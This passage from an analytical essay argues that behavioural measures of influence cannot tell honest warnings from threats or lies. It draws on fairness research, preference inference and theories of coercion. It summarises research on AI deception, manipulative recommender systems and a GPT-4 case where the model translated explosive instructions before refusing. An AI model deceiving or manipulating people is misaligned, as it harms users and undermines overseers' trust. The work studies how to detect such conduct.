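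This works only if the names change places in both distributions. If somebody just undid the first man's warning, moving the driver from 0.1 back to 0.8, the divergence would change to 1.97 bits, because KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The difference would be the same if the deck were sound, so it has nothing to do with danger.

To find out whether a man pushed a driver towards danger, a researcher needs a measure that distinguishes which action is which. The researcher also needs to know which route is dangerous, and no action distribution contains that information.

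### When the shifts are only similar

The result is mathematically trivial. The substantive claim is its premise that matched pairs exist, which the true and false warnings establish. A more serious objection is that exact matches may be rare. If real threats nearly always produced larger shifts than real warnings, a measure could sort most cases correctly even if it failed on a few exact matches.

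To allow for this, imagine a large file of recorded cases, half of them helpful and half wrongful. Let h(x) be the share of the helpful cases that have shift x, and w(x) the share of the wrongful cases that have it. For each shift, the best guess is whichever class is more common there, and the guess is wrong for every case in the other class. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

error = ½ Σ min(h(x), w(x)) = ½ (1 − TV(h, w))

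The second step follows because the smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the gap between them. The total variation distance here is between the two classes of case, whereas earlier it was between one driver's behaviour before and after a message. Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, proves this formula and checks the extreme case in which the classes have identical distributions, so the distance is zero and the error is one half. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) reach a similar conclusion through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. Any test must sometimes err unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap.

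The two warnings are an example of full overlap. Suppose half the men who announce a crack have seen one, and the other half are lying convincingly. Some men are more persuasive than others, so the shifts vary from man to man. But the drivers cannot see the deck, so the shifts do not depend on whether it is cracked. The honest men and the liars then have the same distribution of shifts, and the best classifier is wrong half the time, no matter how many cases are added.

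Honest warnings and threats might overlap only partly. Suppose that a hundred of each produced the following shifts.

| Size of shift | Honest warnings | Threats | Best guess | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 20 | Warning | 20 |
| Medium | 30 | 30 | Either | 30 |
| Large | 20 | 50 | Threat | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | | 70 |

The distance between the classes is half of 0.3 + 0 + 0.3, or 0.3, and the formula gives an error of 0.35, which matches the 70 mistakes in 200 cases. This is better than tossing a coin, but the error is too high to justify accusing people. An error of 5 per cent would require a distance of 0.9.

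Processing the same shifts further cannot separate the classes any better. *The Csiszár order for ranking the importance of input random variables* (2026) restates a standard result that applying a function to two sets of data never raises an f-divergence between them. Whatever score a researcher computes from the shifts in the table, the distance stays at or below 0.3 and the error at or above 35 per cent. Processing can, however, make the separation much worse. Suppose every helpful man moved a driver off the bridge exactly as the first man did, and every wrongful man moved a driver onto it exactly as the man with the flood story did. The full shifts would then separate the classes perfectly. If the researcher kept only the KL divergence, every case would score 1.65 bits and the error would be 50 per cent.

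The equal split between the classes is artificial, and Nielsen also gives the formula for unequal ones. If only 50 messages in a thousand are threats and the shifts are distributed as in the table, honest warnings outnumber threats at every size of shift. Even the large shifts include 190 warnings and only 25 threats. Calling every message a warning therefore produces the fewest mistakes. It is wrong only 5 per cent of the time but never catches a threat, so a low error rate may mean very little when wrongs are rare.

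Watching one man repeatedly can help to classify him, provided that the two kinds of man differ in how their shifts are distributed. If each man always sends the same kind of message, his shifts vary independently, and the two kinds of man are equally common, the best error rate can be bounded using the Bhattacharyya bound, a standard upper limit that Nielsen discusses. With the figures in the table, that rate is below 13 per cent after twenty messages and below 2 per cent after fifty. The honest men and the liars have the same distribution of shifts, so the best error rate for telling them apart stays at 50 per cent however many messages are observed.

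The practical question is therefore how much helpful and wrongful influence overlap in real life, which has to be settled by experiment.

### The same problem in fairness research

Researchers on fairness in machine learning faced a similar problem. A lender gives each applicant a score that predicts whether they will repay, and an auditor wants to know whether the score discriminates against some group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the joint distribution of the score, the group and the actual outcome. An auditor often has only this information, because lenders keep their formulas secret.

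Hardt and colleagues describe two lending scenarios. In the first, the lender combines a person's financial record with something that only indicates their group, such as the language they speak at home. This improves the prediction because the groups repay at different rates, but it looks like profiling. In the second, the lender uses only wealth, which differs between the groups but directly determines the chance of repayment. Using it does not seem discriminatory in the same way.

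They then choose numbers that make the two scenarios statistically identical. Each group is half the population. In the profiling scenario, 88 per cent of the first group repay and 12 per cent of the second. The first group is coded as +1 and the second as −1, while repaying is coded as +1 and defaulting as −1. The financial record is the outcome plus random noise from a standard bell curve, and the score is the record plus the group. In the first group, the scores therefore form a bell curve centred on 2 for the 88 per cent who repay and another centred on 0 for the rest. In the wealth scenario, wealth has this same distribution, and the score is wealth. In both scenarios, an applicant with a score of 1 repays with probability 0.88, whichever group they belong to. Because the joint distributions are identical, an oblivious test that rejects the score in one scenario must reject it in the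 other.

Seeing the underlying features would not help much either. The wealth figure equals the group indicator plus the record, so the same three columns of data fit both scenarios. Hardt and colleagues conclude that an auditor learns nothing further from the features without interpreting them or making causal assumptions about them.

This is the same kind of argument as the one about the bridge. Two situations agree on every quantity the test uses but differ in how those quantities came about, and people care about that difference. But this case differs from the bridge case in two ways, which point in opposite directions.

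One difference is that the fairness example depends on a coincidence. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) point out that the two causal structures would normally produce different data. They produce the same data only because the example's numbers violate faithfulness, which is roughly the condition that variables show no independence beyond what the causal structure implies. The researchers add that such violations arise naturally when people design predictors. The true and false warnings match without such a coincidence, so in this respect the argument about influence is stronger than the fairness argument it follows.

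The other difference is that the fairness tests rely on passive observation, while many measures of influence, such as the bonus Jaques and colleagues used, are already causal. Learning what causes what gives an auditor real progress on the lender's score. But in the bridge example, the researcher may know that the man's words caused the detour and still not know whether he helped.

Kilbertus and colleagues approached the fairness problem with causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is a dispute about admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and within departments they did slightly better than men. If an auditor considers it acceptable for gender to affect admission through the choice of department, department is what Kilbertus and colleagues call a "resolving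 variable". The auditor looks for paths from gender to the decision that do not pass through any resolving variable. In the lending example, if wealth is a resolving variable, the score based on wealth passes, while the profiling score fails because group membership reaches it by another path.

This separates the two scenarios, but only because the auditor has added two things that were not in the statistics. The first is the graph, which may be wrong. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, warns that a predictor designed to be fair under a mistaken graph can be unfair in use, and develops tools for checking how sensitive it is to unmeasured causes. The second is a moral judgement about which paths are acceptable. Someone could treat the bridge the same way, accepting influence that passes through a true belief about the deck and rejecting influence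 that passes through fear of the speaker, but they could not get the paths or the judgements about them from the shift.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes two people whose preferences an AI system could change. Bob does not want the system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more of them. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but if it does, she becomes energetic and wants more nudges. The paper gives both cases the same states, actions and consequences, and the same numerical values for what each person wants before and after. Any rule that uses only this mathematical structure must therefore treat the two alike, even though most readers will want the system to leave Bob alone and many will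 want it to nudge Diana.

This example goes further than the bridge case because the description includes the person's wishes as well as their behaviour. It is also more open to dispute, since Diana may be entitled to stay on her couch. Carroll and colleagues accept that a critic could call the description incomplete and ask them to add the missing facts. They answer that getting everything morally relevant from people would be very hard in practice, especially as numerical rewards.

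### Using the size of influence without classifying it

A defender of size measures can accept this argument and reply that the measures were never meant to classify anything. That reply is good enough for someone who only wants to know how much a message mattered, but it is weaker when a designer attaches consequences to the number.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* lists heavy penalties on influence among the ways to remove an AI system's incentive to manipulate people. If a designer deducts one point per bit of shift, the man with the crack and the man with the threat each lose 1.65 points by speaking. The second man may value a quiet street at two points, so he would still speak. The first man wants nothing from the driver, so he has no gain to offset the penalty and stays silent. An equal penalty can therefore stop honest warnings but not threats. The designer could fix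 this by crediting speakers for the driver's safety, but then the credit would distinguish the two men, and it is not a function of the shift.

The same paper argues against treating every significant change in a person as harm, because people change without being manipulated and many changes are good for them, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. Carroll and colleagues find that if a designer forbids all influence on people's preferences, the only optimal policy in most of their examples is to do nothing. This would be a strange result for a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to influence people for the better. Their more permissive rule allows influence only if the person would prefer it to inaction both as they are and as they might become. This rule protects Bob, but it also forbids the influence that would get Diana off the couch.

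Rewards have the opposite fault, since the designer gives both men 1.65 points. They may even favour the wrongdoer, because a man can give a true warning only on a morning when there is a crack, but he can invent a crack or make a threat on any morning. An agent rewarded only for influence therefore has more chances to earn points by lies or threats than by true warnings. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* has agents maximise control over future states rather than influence over others. The designer has to choose whether an agent should increase its own control or somebody else's, and selfish or altruistic behaviour follows from that choice. Such a scheme may still go wrong, but it makes the designer take the moral decision openly.

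Flagging cases for human review is the most promising of these uses. Hardt and colleagues recommend oblivious tests for a similar purpose, which is to find possible problems that need closer investigation, not to prove that a system is fair or unfair. In the example with 50 threats among a thousand messages, a reviewer who looked only at the large shifts would read 215 messages and find 25 threats, but would miss the other 25. About one in nine of the messages read would be a threat, compared with one in twenty for messages picked at random. Judged only by the reviewer's effort and the threats caught, reading the large shifts would be worthwhile if missing a threat were at least eight times as bad as reading a harmless message. The reviewer would also need to see the messages, and sometimes to inspect the bridge. If the classes overlapped completely, the flagged messages would contain no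 more wrongs than a random sample, and the only reason to read them first would be that they had changed behaviour the most.

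## Whether more behavioural data would separate the pairs

The proof that a shift-only measure must score matched cases alike depends on a narrow reading of "behaviour", in which the researcher knows only how often the driver takes the bridge with and without the message. But behaviour also includes what the man says on other days, what he does if she ignores him, and how she reacts when she finds out the truth. A defender of behavioural measurement can therefore accept the proof and ask for more data.

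### The speaker's policy

Suppose the bridge is unsafe on half of all days. An honest speaker warns drivers on exactly those days. A liar tosses a coin each morning and warns them only if it lands heads. The driver trusts both speakers equally and never inspects the bridge, so she takes it with probability 0.1 after a warning from either one and with probability 0.8 on days without a warning.

| | Honest speaker | Liar |
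|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between message and route | 0.40 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Mutual information between message and bridge | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Days on which she crosses an unsafe bridge | 5 in 100 | 22.5 in 100 |
| Days on which she avoids a sound bridge | 10 in 100 | 27.5 in 100 |

Each man speaks on half the days and changes the driver's behaviour by the same amount, so the top row is the same for both. Listening to the honest man removes all her doubt about the deck, which gives her one bit of information because the deck's two states are equally likely. Listening to the liar tells her nothing about the deck. Each man sends her round by the road on 55 days in 100, but she crosses an unsafe bridge four and a half times as often if she listens to the liar.

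To work out the last three rows, somebody has to know what the message means and inspect the deck every day, including the days when the man is silent. Watching only the man and the driver would not be enough. A man who warned drivers only on days when the deck was sound would also score 1 bit, although the driver would then cross an unsafe bridge on 40 days in 100.

A record of true statements does not prove good faith either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. Someone can also make many false statements in good faith. A short-sighted man who mistakes random shadows for cracks could have the same record as the liar.

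Suppose a toll collector on the longer road, like the honest man, warns drivers on exactly the unsafe days. He does so only for the toll money, and he never lies, because the council would take the booth away from him if he did. The driver responds to him as she does to the honest man, and every figure in the honest man's column is the same for the collector.

Strictly, a speaker's policy covers every possible state of the world, including those with no toll. In those states, the honest man would still warn drivers, but the collector would not. Their policies therefore differ, but no record of actual days will show the difference while the toll is in force.

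This difference may not matter morally. The driver got a true warning when she needed one, and the collector is at worst indifferent to her, like the designer who kept the reminder only because it worked. His motive does matter in practice, because he would have a reason to invent cracks if the council stopped checking, and knowing his motive helps predict what he would do then.

### Ignored threats and discovered lies

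Ten drivers in a hundred take the bridge despite the message, so a patient researcher could find out what happens to them. The researcher could also tell some drivers the facts, including what the man really planned to do, and see which way they go.

| Message | What happens if the driver ignores it | Her route once she knows the facts |
|---|---|---|
| True warning | The deck may give way | Longer road |
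| False warning | Nothing | Bridge |
| Sincere threat | The man smashes her windscreen | Longer road |
| Bluff threat | Nothing | Bridge |

With both columns, a researcher can tell the true warning from the false one and the sincere threat from the bluff. The right-hand column is misleading by itself, because a driver who learns that a threat was sincere has good reason to stay off the bridge. Anyone who treated a return to the bridge as the sign of wrongful influence would conclude that the man who throws stones did not wrongfully influence her. The driver's anger might be better evidence of wrongful influence than her route.

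The false warning and the bluff, the pair Anderson used to argue that a threat is worse than a lie, still have identical entries. Their words differ, and the researcher may add these because words are behaviour, but somebody then has to interpret them. "Nice windscreen" can be a compliment, or a threat if the speaker is holding a stone. An extract from the philosopher Ned Block in edX's online course *24.09x Minds and Machines* illustrates the general point. The same movements might be a throw if they had one mental cause, and a dance to shake off ants if they had another. A researcher who records that a man "threatened" someone has already interpreted what he was doing.

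The medicine app shows a further limit. A patient who learns that the nine o'clock deadline was invented may keep opening the app at nine because he has come to like the routine. The app still deceived him, even though his behaviour did not change when he found out.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The drivers who defy the threat may also be unusual. Perhaps most of them drive lorries with high cabs and thick windscreens. If so, how the man treats them is a poor guide to what he would have done to the driver in the small car if she had not obeyed him.

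The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses these levels, labelling them seeing, doing and imagining.

- *Observation* (seeing) concerns what one fact suggests about another. A shop's records can show that customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss.
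- *Intervention* (doing) concerns what would happen if someone changed something, such as doubling a price. Sales records alone cannot settle this, because earlier price rises may have happened in different conditions.
- *Counterfactuals* (imagining) concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. Experiments alone cannot settle this either, since nobody can go back to patients who took a drug and see how the same people would have fared without it.

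Abolishing the toll for a month would reveal the toll collector's motive. Observing that he is silent on days when the booth takes little money would not, because his silence may be the reason it takes little. Like abolishing the toll, the influence bonus that Jaques and colleagues gave their agents belongs to the level of intervention.

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem makes the separation between the levels precise. As *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) states it, agreement between two causal models at one level does not generally imply agreement at a higher one. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observational data leave questions at the higher levels open. The higher levels do, however, determine the lower ones. *A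 Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes the move down the levels as a kind of projection, which can map different higher-level facts to the same lower-level ones.

Two imaginary populations of a hundred drivers show how this affects the bridge.

| How the driver behaves | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bridge unless she hears the message | 70 | 80 |
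| Always takes the bridge | 10 | 0 |
| Always takes the road | 20 | 10 |
| Takes the bridge only if she hears the message | 0 | 10 |

In each population, eighty drivers take the bridge without the message and ten take it with the message. An experiment that gave the message to randomly chosen drivers would get the same results in both. But population B contains ten contrary drivers, who take the bridge because they are told not to. If the deck is cracked, an honest warning puts those ten in danger, but nobody in population A.

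The same uncertainty applies to any single driver. After the message, ninety drivers are on the road. The message put seventy of them there in population A and eighty in population B, so the chance that a given driver on the road is there because of the message is between 78 and 89 per cent. If the researcher assumes that nobody is contrary, the chance is 78 per cent. The experiment gives only the range, and the researcher has to make an assumption about people to get a single figure.

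### Reading intention and deception off behaviour

Perhaps a speaker's intentions just are patterns in how he reacts to interventions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea. It informally defines an agent as intending an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were sure of getting the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

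This test separates the toll collector from the honest man. If the collector got the toll whatever he did, he wouldn't care whether he spoke, but the honest man would still speak. If a strong net hung under the bridge so that nobody could be hurt, the collector would still want the driver on his road, but the honest man would no longer have his reason for speaking.

People often act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and would keep her money if giving achieved only one of these. Their full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would make another action just as good if they were all guaranteed.

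That definition refers to the agent's own beliefs and values. Ward and colleagues add a version that refers only to behaviour, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when somebody fixes the outcome in advance. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy, whatever the intervention, and chooses one policy over another only when it is strictly better. A man who shouts warnings every morning out of habit does not meet these conditions. He might go on shouting after the net was in place, and someone using the test would wrongly conclude that he had never cared about anyone's safety.

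They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had therefore intended the user to get help.

Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have failed to recognise what the text was until the user named the explosive, or that the mention of it may have led the model to give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful.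 An intervention meant to guarantee one outcome can also change an agent's information or priorities. The toll collector, if guaranteed an income, might likewise suspect that someone was investigating him.

Someone also has to choose the right outcome to test. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a recommender system scores a point whenever a user watches something. The user will watch any programme that matches their taste and any addictive programme. The system can earn the maximum score by matching tastes or by showing only addictive programmes. These two policies are a matched pair, because the user watches every time under both. Ward and colleagues show that the system with the addictive policy intends the user to watch, and the same reasoning applies to the system that matches tastes. Replacing the user with someone immune to temptation does separate the policies, because that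 person would watch only the well-matched programmes. But someone then has to decide which of the user's responses come from temptation and which from taste.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* similarly treats a system as having intent if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, describe this as a "fully behavioural lens" that leaves open how the system computes. One test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. Including intent is meant to rule out accidents, such as a single manipulative message from a system still learning by trial and error. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* acknowledges that there is no agreement on how to measure intent or how much of it should count.

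Deception can have a behavioural definition too. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses definitions from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, an earlier paper by Ward and others. Under these definitions, someone believes a claim if she acts as though she had observed it to be true and would have acted differently if she had observed it to be false. A speaker deceives her about the claim if he intentionally causes her decision, she believes the claim, it is false, and he does not believe it himself.

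These definitions finally separate the false warning from the bluff, because the false warning deceives the driver about the deck and the bluff deceives her about what the man will do. Under them, the short-sighted man does not count as deceiving her, since he would say nothing if somebody walked him onto the deck and showed him that it was sound. But a sincere threat involves no deception, and neither does a true warning, so a test for deception would have to work alongside a separate test for coercion.

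Sahbane and colleagues tried the definitions in a small game. A signalling agent sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a signal to a second agent, which bets on the number. Usually both gain from a correct bet, but in one round in ten the signaller gains more if the bet is one step off. An honest signaller always reports the number, while a deceptive one misreports it in those rounds. The bettor does best to follow the signal with either signaller, so it responds to a given signal in the same way. The researchers first trained a signaller with its influence over the bettor removed. It learned nothing, because influencing the bettor was its only way to earn points. They then let the signaller keep its influence but rejected any policy that met the definition of deception in any possible state of the game, and it learned the best honest policy. The check required knowing the true number and exactly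 how both agents would respond, which is easy in a game this small. The researchers warn that checking every state may be intractable in larger problems.

In another of their games, a signaller is weak one time in ten and always defends its position so as to look strong. Under the definition of belief, it does not believe that it is weak even when it has seen that it is, because it would do the same if it were strong. This is odd, since we would ordinarily say that a bluffer knows he is bluffing. The verdict of deception is still right, because the signaller does not believe that it is strong either.

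### When all possible behaviour matches

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that even complete information about a system's behaviour doesn't settle whether it is intelligent. He held that two systems could match in everything they do and everything they would do in other circumstances, yet one could be intelligent and the other not at all, because they process information differently. His example was a machine that draws its answers from an enormous stored list of sensible conversations. It answers as an intelligent person would, but Block thinks it has no intelligence of its own.

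Philosophers had already raised similar difficulties about other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if she believes it is ice cream, so behaviour depends on desires and beliefs together, and different combinations might produce the same behaviour. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and one can also imagine people who perfectly pretend to be in pain. Block accepted these objections for pain and belief, but he thought that intelligence needed a new argument, because it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could perfectly pretend to be intelligent.

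*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes Block's argument and maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The older argument about pretenders may matter more for manipulation, since nobody needs to doubt that the speaker has a mind.

Imagine a toll collector who warns drivers only to collect the toll, but who would start caring about their safety, and so keep warning them, as soon as the toll was abolished. No intervention on the toll would distinguish him from the honest man. If we stipulate that nothing else would either, the two men would behave the same way in every possible situation, although one now acts from greed and the other from concern. Many people would think less of the greedy man, but it is much harder to say that he wrongs the driver, who gets the same true warning from him and would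 get it in any circumstances.

The guilt prompt is harder to dismiss. Two designers send it, but only one thinks the guilt excessive, so on Noggle's 1996 account only she manipulates the patient. Suppose she is such a perfect actor that she would never reveal her opinion, even to a close friend or under any threat. If beliefs are more than dispositions to behave, one designer still manipulates the patient and the other does not, but no behavioural data will ever show which. If beliefs are only such dispositions, the designers do not disagree, so there is no pair to separate. The objective version of the account avoids this problem because it counts both designers as doing the same thing to him.

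Block's argument is a minor worry in practice. Nobody has records of everything a speaker would do, so most of the uncertainty comes from untested circumstances, and few people can keep up a perfect performance in all of them.

### What the listener wants

So far the missing information has mostly concerned the speaker, but a researcher also needs to know what the listener wants in order to judge whether a shift went against her interests. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's choices alone do not determine what she wants.

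They describe a person as a pair, consisting of a reward function (what she wants) and a planner (how she gets from her wants to her actions, with all her biases and mistakes). Write R for the reward function, p for the planner and π for her policy, meaning what she does in every situation. A pair fits the person if

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward. More behavioural data would not separate the pairs, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of the policy.

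The patient with the app opens it more often when he gets the guilt prompt. He may want to be healthy but be forgetful, in which case the prompt helps him. Or he may care more about a peaceful evening than about a small gain in health but be easily shamed, in which case the prompt makes him act against what he wants. Both accounts predict the same rise, from 50 to 80 per cent of evenings. New experiments could count against a particular version of either account, but someone free to revise its assumptions about the patient's weaknesses could always make it fit the results.

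Preferring the simplest account is not enough to find the right one, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that some very simple accounts are absurd. In one, a person wants nothing and just follows her policy. In another, she wants only to do exactly what she does. In a third, she hates everything she does and always chooses the worst option. Any sensible account also has an opposite of about the same complexity, in which she wants the reverse of what she seems to want and is thoroughly bad at getting it.

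Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, but this claim is weaker. They argue for it informally and label it a conjecture. A similar argument would seem to undermine physics, since a "law" that listed every event in history would also fit the evidence, yet physicists manage to avoid such laws. Even if simplicity is a better guide than Armstrong and Mindermann think, it is still an extra principle the researcher brings to the data.

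An appendix to the paper applies the result to influence. Suppose an advertisement changes what a customer buys. It may have changed her wants while she stayed rational throughout. It may have overridden her wants without changing them. Or it may have disabled her judgement and, by luck, left her buying what she now wants. Her behaviour fits all three descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding in terms of regret, the gap between how well someone could do by her own reward function and how well she actually does. This definition distinguishes informative from manipulative advertisements, but only after somebody has supplied the reward function. It is also very broad, since a system that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding her wants.

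Looking inside the person may help when behaviour can't settle what they want. In another appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls, matching his bet to see his cards. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that he is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence, but would still have to establish that the variable labelled "cards" tracks the cards. In ordinary life we would watch how Alice plays when she already knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we rely on many assumptions about people to interpret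 such evidence.

### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They infer that people share many of these assumptions, since people routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree. Machine learning researchers often assume that people choose better options more often and err at random. This assumption works well in some settings but fails when people repeat the same mistake, as a forgetful patient does.

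Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can learn about an AI system by making stronger assumptions. They assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its own decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it, and that it always picks the decision it expects to score best, using a score the observer can also see. Its choices are predictable in that setting, but become harder to predict when the setting changes.

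Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments, with blood pressure also affecting the result. They construct two internal models, both of which match everything the observer has seen. They then suppose that every patient takes a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Under one model, the first treatment now succeeds for 20 per cent of patients and the second for 80 per cent. Under the other, the figures are 80 and 40 per cent. The observer cannot tell which model the system uses, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

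The assumptions do help in other cases. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision after a known change of this kind. They also show that watching the system in several settings narrows the possibilities further. An observer who knows that something has changed, but not how, cannot rule out any decision.

Bellot and colleagues also ask what the system believes about the harm it does, where a decision harms someone if she would have been better off without it. This resembles the question of whether a speaker expects his listener to end up worse off than if he had said nothing. Because the question is counterfactual, behaviour can only narrow the answer to a range, much as the experiment on drivers could show only that between none and ten of them were in danger. Behaviour reveals even less about fairness. They take a system to intend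 fairness if it expects that a person would do equally well had they belonged to another group, and they prove that any behaviour is consistent with that intention. These results also assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise. If it is pursuing some other goal, with no known connection to the visible score, its behaviour puts no limit on which decision it would prefer in the new setting.

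A more direct way to get the missing information from people is to ask them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that a social network could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and could ask after a change in their habits whether they approve. Asking assumes that people are good judges of their own interests, which seems a reasonable default, and it seems more respectful than deducing the patient's wishes from how often he opens an app. But a company may not want to hear the answer, and a man whom a recommender has turned into a conspiracy theorist will say he is glad of the change. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A designer could ask the patient about guilt prompts before the first one and again after a month, but if his answers differed, she would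 still have to decide which to respect.

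## How theories of coercion and the law draw the line

A researcher who knew what a speaker and a listener would do in every situation, and what each of them wants, still could not always tell extortion from a sale. A man hangs a chain across a bridge and tells each driver that he will unhook it for five pounds. Nine drivers in ten pay. He has never looked up who owns the bridge, and he would carry on in the same way if he found out. His conduct and motive are therefore the same whether the bridge is his or public, and so are the drivers' conduct and wishes. If the bridge is his, he is selling a crossing and does the drivers no wrong, but if it is public, he wrongs them by extorting money to let them use their own road.

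The researcher could check the land register to see who owns the bridge. She would also have to accept that owning it entitles him to charge drivers for crossing. That entitlement is not a fact about what he or the drivers do or want.

### Two baselines for one proposal

Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers by how a proposal would affect the listener. A threat is a proposal to make her worse off if she refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she agrees. Both definitions need a baseline against which to judge whether she is better or worse off. Robert Nozick described two in his 1969 essay "Coercion". Kiener explains in *Coercion* that one is the course of events people would normally expect, and the other is the course of events morality requires.

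The two baselines usually agree. "Your money or your life" is a threat by either one, because people don't expect a stranger to shoot them for keeping their wallet, and a stranger ought not to. But Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day the owner says that he will not beat him tomorrow if, and only if, the slave now performs some task. The slave dislikes the task but would rather do it than be beaten.

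| Baseline | Without the proposal | With the proposal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected course of events | A beating | The task or a beating | Offer: he gains a way to avoid the beating |
| Morally required course of events | No beating and no slavery | The task or a beating | Threat: he must now work for what the owner already owes him |

The slave does the same thing whichever verdict is right. If he would almost never perform the task unasked and nearly always performs it after the proposal, the shift in his behaviour is large under either verdict. A measure based only on this shift takes the expected course of events as its baseline. A researcher might estimate how he would have behaved as a free man, but she could not infer from that estimate that the owner ought to have freed him.

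Nozick thought the right baseline is the one the listener prefers. The slave prefers the morally required course of events, so the owner is threatening him. In another of Nozick's examples, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 says he will now sell it only if the addict also does something disagreeable. Morality presumably requires the dealer not to sell drugs at all, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, and by that baseline the dealer is making a threat.

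This rule still needs a moral premise. The slave's preference is a fact about him, but it only determines which baseline applies. To work out what the moral baseline contains, somebody has to judge that the owner ought not to beat him. A record of what the courts enforce cannot replace that judgement, because the law of a slave-owning society might allow the beating.

People who agree about all the facts may still disagree about rights. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, throwing a woman overboard at sea would violate her rights, but it is less clear that refusing her an easy rescue would. If she has no right to an easy rescue, a man in a boat could demand an exorbitant payment for pulling her out without threatening her.

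Relying on preferences alone also has odd results. Michael Gorr, who proposed an account of coercion along these lines, accepted that if Jones severely disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change his habits for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones.

### The case against a moral baseline

In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) argues that a moral baseline gets the order of explanation backwards. Socialists and defenders of the free market have long argued about whether employers coerce workers who must choose between a bad job and starvation, and both sides assume that coercion would count against the system. But if an employer coerces only when he acts outside his rights, the two sides must settle what his rights are before they can call the wage coercive. That would already settle the moral argument, so calling the wage coercive would add nothing to it.

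Kiener reports three versions of this complaint: that moralised definitions make the concept of coercion redundant, that they are circular, and that they reverse the order of explanation. Circularity is the easiest to answer. A slave has a right not to be beaten whatever anyone thinks about coercion, so a definition can refer to that right without being circular. Redundancy is harder to answer, because on such a definition "he coerced her" adds little to "he proposed to violate her rights to get what he wanted".

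Zimmerman thinks coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom. Once the robber has drawn a gun, his victim does what she most wants to do, but she did not want to face that choice. Zimmerman therefore tries to explain what is coercive about the slave owner's proposal without mentioning rights. He keeps the expected course of events as the baseline and concedes that the owner is making an offer. But he calls the offer coercive because the slave would strongly prefer to start out free, which is feasible and which the owner actively prevents.

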